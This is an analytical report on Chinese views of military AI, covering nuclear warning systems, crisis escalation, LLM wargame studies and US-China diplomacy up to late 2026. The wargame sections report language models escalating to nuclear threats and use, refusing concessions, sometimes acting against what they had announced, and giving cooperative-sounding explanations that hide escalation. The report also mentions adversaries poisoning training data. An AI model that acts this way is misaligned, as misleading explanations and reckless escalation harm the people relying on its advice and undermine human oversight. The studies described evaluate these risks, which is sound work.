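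Several Chinese experts think the danger is overstated. In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Su and Yuan (2023) translate writers who accept that AI improves surveillance but deny that it fundamentally changes whether nuclear weapons survive or get through defences. One expects AI's main effects to remain in conventional war. Others quoted by the Jamestown Foundation argue that drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy reinforced silos, and that nobody can deploy enough underwater drones to search the oceans. These arguments are stronger against the idea of a perfect first strike than against Chen and Zhu's view that doubt alone can cause instability.

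### Other reasons for the build-up

Ding and Jiang write that China is strengthening its nuclear forces because of American threats to its second-strike capability. AI can be only part of the explanation, because Chinese experts feared such threats long before the current wave of military AI. In the interview *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy* (Gady, 2018), Saalman recalled how they reacted to the US nuclear review of 2010. Many saw American long-range conventional missiles as a spear and missile defence as a shield, which together could leave China unable to retaliate.

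The new silos also fit the theory only partly. Three fields in the northern deserts hold 320 of them, and it is a coincidence that this is close to the 290 launchers in the calculation. Commercial satellites can photograph the silos, so better recognition software does not make them much easier to find. Building many visible silos could still be a sensible reaction if China expects hiding to become harder, because an attacker would have to strike each one separately. The silos are also beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. But they would make as much sense if China feared American nuclear missiles, wanted to launch more quickly or wanted a larger arsenal.

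China may have political motives as well. PLA doctrine includes the term "strategic counterbalance", which Kristensen and colleagues read as a possible sign that China wants nuclear weapons to offset American military advantages and shape the wider balance of power. China says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, but it has never said how large that is. It tested a submarine-launched missile in the Pacific in July 2026, and Perry World House found that the test highlighted how uncertain China's motives remain.

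A larger force could also make China's leaders worry less about losing their missiles, which Kristensen and colleagues suggest may make them less likely to overreact. In the calculation, a country with 290 launchers has less reason to fire early than one with 100, though its rival may feel less safe.

### AI for warning and command

China would depend less on how many of its missiles could survive an attack if it launched them before the attacking missiles arrived. The PLA calls this an "early warning counterstrike", and the Pentagon believes China is moving towards it with new radars, infrared satellites and quick-launch missiles in silos. In a 2021 exercise, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered a launch on the spot instead of an evacuation. It is unclear from the account of the exercise whether the battalion's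 missiles were nuclear, and Kristensen and colleagues doubt that such evidence proves a formal change of policy.

Chinese writers on nuclear command are drawn to AI mainly because launching on warning leaves officers only minutes to decide whether an attack is real. The writers Su and Yuan translate want software to compare intelligence from many sources, recognize an attack faster and predict where an enemy might deploy nuclear weapons. Some also want it to protect communications from hacking and jamming and automatically repair damaged networks. Orders would then be more likely to reach the missiles, which would strengthen deterrence without adding warheads.

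Some scholars think better information could calm a crisis. Chen and Zhu argued that when governments distrust each other, more efficient reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information about a rival's actions. In 2022 a scholar at Dalian Maritime University added that AI could make warning systems more reliable and help verify compliance with arms control agreements. The same satellite software could reassure a government that its rival is not preparing to attack, but could also help it find the rival's missiles.

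These writings are poor evidence of what China has installed. Su and Yuan selected quotations to illustrate a range of opinions, so the quotations do not show how many experts hold each view. Two of the PLA analysts they quote were following a British scholar's article, and Saalman notes that Western writing informs much of the Chinese debate. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) describes both Beijing and Washington as opaque about AI in their nuclear command systems. The Stockholm institute SIPRI calls the extent of AI's use an area of growing uncertainty.

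### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or by missing a real one (a false negative). Chinese technical authors have worried more about false negatives, according to *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman 2018), which reviewed 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom 2026) reports that American military analysts do not put the same emphasis on missed attacks. China's concern makes sense for a small force that expects to be attacked first, but a system tuned to miss nothing will usually raise more false alarms.

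The US military tries to prevent false alarms from starting a war by requiring two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, normally infrared satellites and radar. Suppose that on a tense day the chance of a real attack is one in 10,000, and that a single sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When it raises an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9 percent. If a second, equally accurate sensor must also detect an attack, and the two make unrelated errors, that chance rises to about 99 percent. But requiring both sensors raises the chance of missing a real attack from 1 to about 2 percent, and waiting for the second takes time.

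Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a strict two-sensor rule, although it has built both satellites and radars. Chinese researchers, including some linked to the PLA's Korla missile test complex, want to merge data from several sensors into one assessment, often with machine learning. Merging data can reduce random errors and keep the system working if a sensor fails. But an officer who sees a single high-confidence assessment may not know whether satellite and radar data independently supported it or whether it came mostly from one faulty sensor.

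China's priorities support the same conclusion. Richter and Tom report that a Rocket Force research director was praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Most of the Chinese proposals they found for preventing false alarms were technical, such as filtering out infrared sources that resemble a missile. They admit that outsiders cannot judge with high confidence what rule China uses. Separate assessments from each kind of sensor would suggest that China has kept a second check.

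AI could also cause false alarms in new ways. Training data is especially scarce for nuclear warning, and an enemy could poison what data there is. Ding and Jiang add that a program might be unable to tell a conventional strike from an attempt to destroy nuclear forces when conventional and nuclear weapons share a base. Other Chinese analysts fear that someone could leak deepfakes of senior leaders to a rival's intelligence service.

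### When people defer to the machine

Su and Yuan found that Chinese policy experts, academics and some PLA officers broadly agree that AI should be limited to a supporting role in strategic command and that people should make the final decision. An expert writing in PLA Daily in 2021 cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation. In 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

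Ding and Jiang doubt that human approval is enough. They cite a Carnegie Mellon University team that used AI, satellites and existing networks to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. A commander under that much pressure has little chance to question a recommendation. People also tend to accept a system's output without checking it, and to assume that a new system still includes the safety checks of the old one. Ding and Jiang's example is Lavender, the software that Israel used to identify suspected targets in Gaza. Lavender's operators said they did little more than approve its choices.

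Ding and Jiang worry in particular that American developers will build rivalry with China into their systems, making aggressive recommendations more likely. The same could happen in China, where engineers would train software on scenarios of an American attack. Ding and Jiang recommend several layers of human review for launch decisions and suggest that China urge all nuclear powers to give up launching on warning. They believe the better warning systems they want for China would also give its leaders more time to think. That depends on whether officers use the extra minutes to check the warning or the Rocket Force uses them to launch sooner.

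## Whether AI makes a crisis harder to control

A crisis between China and the United States would probably begin well below the nuclear level, perhaps with a collision at sea or shots at an aircraft near Taiwan. PLA theory holds that China can steer such a crisis and even benefit from it, but many Chinese specialists doubt that this will remain true as armies adopt AI. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick 2024) reviews more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare, written mostly by people in the PLA or the defence industry. Almost every article that dealt with escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control.

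### What PLA theory says about crises

Chinese strategists call managing escalation "war situation control", and the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* gives it a prominent place. Bresnick writes that they seem optimistic that planning and technology will let China control the course of a limited conventional war. They also think a crisis creates opportunities. According to PLA guidance from 2013, measured escalation can help achieve political aims. On this view, China could respond to an American arms sale to Taiwan with threatening exercises, gain a concession and then calm things down.

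Chinese strategists have become more cautious in recent years and less confident about controlling a nuclear crisis. Some American studies describe the theory as underdeveloped, but China has often acted in line with it. Beijing cut military channels to Washington after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and did not answer the US defense secretary's calls during the 2023 spy balloon incident. A government that wants its rival to worry has a reason to ignore its calls, but doing so is safe only if that government can stop the escalation when it chooses.

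The AI specialists dispute this last point. Experts at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale military use of AI would increase the "uncertainty and uncontrollability" of crises. Scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force made a similar argument.

Bresnick stresses that the articles are not official guidance and that nothing suggested Beijing would soon change its approach to crises. The articles may also overstate how common the worry is, because the sample probably overlaps with that of Bresnick's CSET review, which leaned toward writers on deterrence. Wang and colleagues' broader sample contained little about escalation. But CSET's 2020 review found that miscalculation and escalation were among the dangers Chinese experts raised most often when discussing strategic stability. The fear is therefore well established among specialists, but probably less so among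 the officers who would run a crisis.

### How leaders could lose control

Speed is the simplest mechanism in these articles. If software on both sides finds targets and proposes replies within seconds, leaders have less time to learn what happened before they must respond. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* repeats Paul Scharre's comparison of this risk to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 percent within minutes. The index recovered in less than an hour, but a navy could not recover a sunk ship that way.

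Delegating decisions to machines is a separate problem, because a machine can cause trouble even when it works as designed. Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar quoted in the same article, imagines a failed US launch of a conventionally armed long-range missile at a Chinese target. A battle-management program then assigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The submarine is an efficient choice, but using it could leave China seconds instead of minutes to judge whether it is under nuclear attack. Some of the Chinese writers fear that autonomous weapons could push both sides toward "infinite escalation".

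AI errors that no one can explain make it harder to recover from an accident. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes errors that people can identify in a model from those they cannot, and from failures in which natural conditions distort a signal. After a mistaken attack, a government that can show which part failed has a chance of convincing its rival that the attack was an accident. That claim is much less credible if the government's own engineers cannot explain what the software did.

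Other Chinese experts worry that an arms race will lead countries to deploy weapons before testing them properly. A fault that nobody looked for in peacetime may then first appear in a crisis, such as a standoff between two fleets.

The experts also fear that using AI in cyber operations could make a conflict spread. A break-in meant for spying can look like preparation for an attack, and an automated defence might retaliate before anyone knows who was responsible.

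The articles argue that these things could happen but do not measure how likely they are. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that ignorance of a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely only once the two sides are already fighting below the nuclear level. Before that, human decisions remain central.

### An incident with a drone

Chinese officials had expressed similar fears in private some years earlier. Gregory Allen, an American analyst, made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met senior diplomats, heads of military AI research organizations, think tank experts and company executives. His CNAS report *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) quotes one official's fear that AI "will lower the threshold of military action", because states may attack more readily when they risk no casualties. Officials also expected more misperception and unintended escalation,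 since countries had no clear norms for using such systems.

One anonymous official described unintended escalation after a drone incident, which Allen explained in The Verge's *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war*. A country will send a drone into contested airspace where it might not risk a pilot, and the other country will shoot it down, though it might hold its fire against a crewed aircraft. Each government thinks its own action is minor because nobody can die, but neither knows how the other will interpret it. The country that sent the drone may treat the shoot-down as an attack on its forces, and the country that fired may have seen the flight as preparation for a strike.

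The Chinese experts in CSET's 2020 review were optimistic that AI would lower the cost of deploying forces and sending signals. But that lower cost also makes signals harder to interpret. Sending a crewed aircraft near a rival's coast is a serious signal because it puts a pilot in danger, whereas a cheap drone could be a threat, a routine patrol or a navigation error.

A crisis can also be easier to stop when the aircraft lost has no crew. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But Iran had openly said it shot the drone down, so American officials did not have to guess whether a machine had fired by mistake.

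Greater autonomy would make it harder to tell whether an action was ordered. Allen gives the example of a robot that fires a warning shot at enemy troops. If a commander ordered the shot, it signals what will happen next, but if the robot fired automatically, it may signal nothing, and the troops cannot tell which happened. Allen thought China was moving faster than the United States to bring autonomy close to the use of lethal force. He cited the Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram armed helicopter drone that its Chinese maker advertised as able to carry out strikes autonomously. A rival's officers may have little besides such advertising to judge what the drone can do.

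Allen's conversations show that some officials understood the problem in 2018, but the leadership as a whole may not have. CNAS also quotes Zeng Yi, a senior executive at a Chinese arms company, who told a Beijing forum that October, "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting."

### American players as Chinese commanders

A wargame run by Stanford University's Hoover Institution presented human players with a similar accident. According to a participant's account in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, American congressional staff and China specialists played vice chairs of the Central Military Commission. The United States had announced new missiles for Taiwan, and both countries had sent ships to exercise nearby. A Chinese naval commander asked to switch on an untried AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region and had reached 95 percent accuracy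 in tests.

The participant's team allowed the system but required a person to give the final order before it could fire. A few days later the system malfunctioned anyway and fired on an American vessel, killing some of the people aboard. American politicians demanded retaliation, and the United States came close to a formal alliance with Taiwan.

Every group that played the game kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. This is consistent with what PLA Daily publishes about the commander's authority, but the players were Americans in a conference room who were not risking their careers or ships. The organizers scripted the malfunction, so the game provides no evidence of how often such a system would fail. It does illustrate why requiring human approval may not help when the fault is in the part of the system that is supposed to wait for approval.

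### Language models as national leaders

War games with human players are slow and expensive, so researchers have increasingly replaced the players with large language models. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight invented nations over 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions. All five escalated suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. Both studies used models that are now obsolete.

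In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer language models in a more elaborate game. Three American models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then chose their actions at the same time, from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could act differently from what they had announced.

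Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 percent of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. The models never used any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, but only particular scenarios had them, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

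Payne also built in accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action and only that model was told. This resembles the Chinese fear of a malfunction that looks deliberate. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, but in both cases GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme step, so the accident completed an escalation that was well under way. Payne had no human players, so the results cannot show that people would have done better.

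The design of the game may explain much of this behaviour. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which AI players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely. The players avoided war, both in the original version and in one where the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains why their results differed from Payne's. But if the goal is what matters, an officer who asks software how to win a confrontation may get much more dangerous advice than one who asks how to end it.

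Simple changes to a model's settings or instructions can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model from the French company Mistral, ten times for each setting. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its answers, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. A test of one small model can't support that conclusion, especially since they did not measure whether the nations that escalated less still achieved their objectives. An army that cares mostly about winning could also give a model the opposite instruction.

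### How Chinese models behave

The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models, four of them Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's ERNIE and Zhipu's GLM. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about a crisis in which a nuclear power had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Changing the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

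Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers about crises, but nuclear threats were much more common. GLM had the highest combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use, at 23 percent, and ERNIE had the lowest, at 8 percent. Both are Chinese, so a buyer can infer little about how aggressive a model will be from its country of origin.

The models also gave inconsistent answers. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer all five times it received a crisis prompt, and how often its five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option.

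| Model | Developer's country | Same answer all five times | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers to one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 25% | 42% |
| GLM | China | 31% | 34% |
| Llama | United States | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen | China | 37% | 27% |
| Claude | United States | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | United States | 47% | 21% |
| ERNIE | China | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini | United States | 72% | 13% |

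Such inconsistency would be awkward in a headquarters. If a model proposes a nuclear threat in 20 percent of its answers to the same question and five officers each ask once, there is a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one of them sees that proposal. The officers may then disagree about what the software recommends. Consistency does not guarantee caution, however, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

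DeepSeek was also the most sensitive to wording. Its rate of nuclear threats and use rose by 8.3 percentage points when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This result is the most relevant to China because PLA offices have asked for DeepSeek systems by name. But Jensen and colleagues tested the public model in English, and a PLA office would presumably use Chinese. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

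The benchmark has no human answers for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares models with students at American universities who had played four simulations, one of them about the United States, China and Taiwan. Each group played one country or organization and chose economic, security and political actions from a list, over two rounds in all but one simulation. Six models, including Qwen 3.5-Plus, then chose from the same lists.

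In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time, with Qwen at 32 percent. The range fell to between 16 and 33 percent in the second round, when both students and models chose more severe actions. Qwen's increase in severity was the smallest among the models. The models' explanations still mostly used the language of stability and cooperation, so an officer who read only the explanations could miss how far the recommended actions had escalated.

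The fall in agreement is hard to interpret. The students discussed the first-round results before making their next choices, but the prompt that Solopova and colleagues published asked a model to decide for every country and both rounds in one answer. The lack of first-round results may partly explain why the models diverged from the students. The students were also not military officers, so agreeing with them does not prove good judgement.

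Such findings go out of date quickly, as Qwen's record shows. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found an older version, Qwen2 72B, among the three most escalatory of seven models. It also found that models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. In the 2026 nuclear scenarios, by contrast, models chose nuclear options least often for the United States and most often for North Korea.

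### From a simulated leader to a headquarters

Software in a headquarters usually has a much narrower job than a model that plays a head of state and decides a country's whole policy. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, separates systems that gather and display information from those that propose courses of action. Many of the PLA's tenders were for narrow jobs, such as recognizing submarines. Payne's results hardly apply to a program that recognizes ships, because it does not choose between a threat and a concession. Such a program could still worsen a crisis by mistaking a fishing boat for a warship.

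The simulations are more relevant to software that drafts plans, which some PLA offices also want. Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with three American models and found that Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. An army's choice of model may therefore affect the advice it gets about striking civilian targets. But Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The PLA can retrain an open model on its own doctrine, connect it to its own data and forbid some recommendations, and any of these changes could make the model safer or more dangerous.

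Military developers may test for things other than escalation. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), which uses a wargame platform called MiaoSuan, reports how often an AI player wins but not how much it escalates. The player won more than half its games in only two of 13 scenarios. A developer could improve the software's tactics and raise its win rate without learning how it would affect a crisis.

Simulations with only AI players also leave out the officers who would receive the advice. As Computer Weekly points out, Payne did not directly test automation bias, people's tendency to defer to machines. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, expect AI to affect how fast officials decide, how they perceive events and how readily they fall into groupthink. The software need not be aggressive to have these effects. For example, if every adviser has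 read the same summary from the same system, nobody may think to question it.

Most of the Chinese specialists worry about machines that react too quickly, fail in ways nobody can explain or fire without a clear order, rather than about aggressive models. A turn-based game cannot test the fear about speed. To do that, researchers would have to connect two automated defence systems, give the supervising officers only seconds to intervene, and count how often a false detection led to shots.

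## China's official warnings, votes and agreements

Chinese diplomats have also long raised the specialists' fear of machines that fire without a clear order. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

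### A ban on use and a narrow definition

In 2016 China suggested a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, similar to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a short protocol banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. No other permanent member of the UN Security Council had supported a ban. Kania noted that on the same day the Chinese air force published details of a competition for autonomous drone swarms.

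A ban on use can have some effect even if it does not cover development. The laser protocol bans the use and transfer of blinding weapons but not their development, and a laser built to blind people has few other purposes. An autonomous drone, however, may be an ordinary drone with different software. Under China's proposal, an army could develop that software and train with it for years, then switch it on in a war.

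China also defined lethal autonomous weapons very narrowly, listing five features in its position paper for the same meeting. A useful test of the definition is the version of Russia's V2U drone that Ukraine recovered in late 2025, which had no modem.

| Feature | Meaning in the Chinese paper | Does the V2U have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes |
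| Autonomy | No person intervenes at any point in the task | Probably |
| No termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills whatever the conditions or targets | Probably not by design |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and goes beyond what people expected | No evidence |

If a weapon must have all five features to fit the definition, the ban would not cover the V2U or any swarm that obeys a recall order. The fourth feature makes the ban nearly redundant, because the laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

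In a 2022 paper, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable weapons. The unacceptable weapons had the same five features. An acceptable weapon could be highly autonomous, but people had to be able to suspend it at any time, and it had to comply with the laws of war.

China's papers classify a weapon as acceptable only if people can suspend it. Nobody can call off a V2U drone that has no modem, so it fails this test, but it doesn't meet the papers' definition of an unacceptable weapon either. The papers therefore leave open the status of such weapons, which matter most in practice because they can operate despite jamming.

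### The papers of 2021 and 2025

In December 2021, again in Geneva, China submitted its first position paper on military AI as a whole. In it, China asked all countries, especially major powers, to develop the technology prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also said that weapons should remain under human control and that people should be responsible for them. It warned that military AI could cause miscalculation, damage trust between governments and escalate conflicts. Chinese scholars describe these dangers at greater length.

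The State Council's white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, largely repeated these positions. It presented AI, outer space and cyberspace as new areas that need international rules, and it complained about countries that restrict access to technology in the name of security. Chinese officials are therefore asking the leading military power both to show restraint and to stop trying to limit China's progress.

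Neither document sets a testing standard, names a Chinese system that the principles would affect, or proposes a way for outsiders to check compliance. China has also published nothing for the PLA comparable to the US directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. The directive permits waivers and the Pentagon can change it, but foreign officers can read it and ask whether a new weapon went through the review.

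### Votes and summit texts

Governments have also dealt with military AI at the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to adopt a resolution, and at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. None of the texts in the table is legally binding.

| Text | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
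| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | Against | For |
| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | For | Against | For |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The 2023 resolution asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. It passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The 2024 resolution did the same for military AI in general and affirmed that international law applies to it. It passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea voting against.

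Russia considers existing law sufficient and has opposed moving the debate out of the CCW. It voted against further resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2024 and 2025. The United States supported the earlier resolutions but also voted against in 2025.

China's record is less consistent. It has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which neither Russia nor the United States wants, but it abstained on a resolution that only asked for opinions. It prefers to discuss the issue in the CCW, arguing that the main military powers and their experts already meet there. But the CCW's consensus rule gives those powers a veto, so China can support a treaty there with little risk of having to sign one.

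About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul blueprint, but China did not, possibly because it was more specific than the call to action China had endorsed in The Hague. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present accepted the declaration, and for the first time the United States was not among them. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted limits but did not want to fall behind Russia and China.

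China refused to endorse the blueprint in 2024, although doing so would have created no enforceable obligations and would have let China criticize the United States for any breach. Chinese officials presumably thought that the wording might one day limit the PLA, or at least embarrass it. If so, this suggests that they regard the texts China does endorse as slightly more than propaganda.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

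China made its most specific commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Xi and Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting. The two leaders also called for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI.

The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, and in May 2024 State Department official Paul Dean had publicly urged China and Russia to match them. Russia did not join the Lima statement.

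The Lima statement covers much less than American policy does. The 2022 US nuclear review promised to keep a person involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision, which would include parts of the warning system. The Lima statement covers only the decision, so it would allow China to use machine learning to merge satellite and radar data into a single assessment and give a leader five minutes to respond to it.

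The promise also required little of China. Beijing stores nearly all its warheads apart from their missiles, and the Communist Party, which insists on commanding the army, has its own reasons not to let software launch nuclear weapons. Four months earlier, China had suspended lower-level talks with Washington on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. Officials might have used those talks to work out what their leaders' promise required.

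### The warnings of 2026

In March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, China's defence ministry criticized the American military's use of AI. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned that giving algorithms power over life and death would weaken ethical restraint in war and that the technology could run out of control. He compared the possible result to the film *The Terminator*. Six weeks later PLA Daily, which answers to the same leadership, cited the war as a reason to adopt military AI faster.

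The most striking warnings came within days of each other in September. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that listed six main risks from AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that one was a threat to the security of China's political regime. Chen's ministry is the civilian intelligence service, and the regime's security is one of its main concerns. *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, links Beijing's new anxiety to the hacking ability of the best models. A small team in California had recently said that it used AI to build a "worm" that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, an app that much of China relies on.

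Chen's essay is therefore poor evidence about fears of an arms race. It does give good reason to think that senior officials believe AI can hurt China, because a minister who only wanted to slow the Americans would be unlikely to describe how the technology threatens the party's own rule.

Days earlier, the heads of leading American AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of the most advanced models. A reporter asked the foreign ministry about this on 14 September, adding that Amodei considered a Chinese lead a danger to American security. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that spreading "threat narratives" served nobody's interests and disrupted AI governance, according to a Xinhua report on PLA Daily's website.

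Rao describes this as a rejection of the calls to slow down, but Guo did not address the slowdown directly and may have been objecting mainly to the portrayal of China as a threat. Either way, if China's main aim was to slow the United States, it missed an easy chance to applaud American companies' own proposal to slow down. It may have feared that Washington would then demand the same of Chinese companies.

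Two days later Defence Minister Dong Jun called for stronger international oversight of AI at the Xiangshan Forum, China's main defence conference. Dong argued that concern about the misuse of military AI should lead governments to share experience and coordinate their rules, according to the Russian news site Infox, which was summarizing a Bloomberg report. He also proposed more risk analysis, new regulations and new oversight mechanisms. None of the proposals in the summary would open the PLA's own programmes to inspection.

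Dong had a receptive audience. *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (Chu, 2026) reports that about 2,000 officers, diplomats and academics from 100 countries attended. Pakistan's defence secretary, Muhammad Ali, said technology was "compressing the strategic timeline", and representatives of Bangladesh, Malaysia and Laos expressed concern too. China gains diplomatically from raising a danger that smaller countries already worry about, especially when the United States is at war, so it has a reason to issue warnings whether or not its leaders believe them. But the other countries' concern shows that China didn't invent the danger.

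### The Washington summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two days of talks had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late that night the White House released a list of results that included the incident line.

The two governments' accounts largely match. Xinhua's news alert *Urgent* (2026) announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

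*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries had already met once for the dialogue before the summit. It calls the dialogue their first, although Biden administration officials had held similar talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. The Geneva talks had no second round, so the November date was a small test of whether this dialogue would last.

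Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. For example, an American company's model might break into a Chinese bank, or a Chinese drone might fire on an American ship because of a software fault. The channel could help with both, but reporting the second would embarrass the PLA and reveal something about its weapons. Unlike Qi Haotian's proposal for such a channel, the published terms do not list what a message should contain.

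The name adds to the uncertainty. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and announced a channel for "SI incidents". In a statement on PLA Daily's website, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but Xinhua's announcement used "AI". Most people would not use the term "super intelligence" for a program that misidentifies a fishing boat as a warship, so an official could use the wording as an excuse to keep military accidents out of the channel.

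The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgement in command. Armies do not release their targeting software to the public, so the exchange would reach military systems only indirectly, through the commercial models that armies adapt.

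Work on crisis communications moved faster than in previous years. Chinese and American officers held the fourth meeting of their working group on crisis communication and prevention in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and misjudgement, according to the Chinese Ministry of National Defense's *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026). The ministry's account did not mention AI. The meeting is still relevant to the drone accidents that Chinese officials fear, because an officer who wants to explain a malfunction needs the other side to answer the phone, which China declined to do in 2023.

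### What Shenzhen produced

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent said on American television the next day that they had reached an agreement on military AI.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He then said both sides had agreed that no major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

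A rule that people must take part in every military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target. If people had to take part only in launching major operations, a general could approve an invasion and leave the individual strikes to software. Chinese proposals for "micro decision centres" would comply with this weaker rule without any changes.

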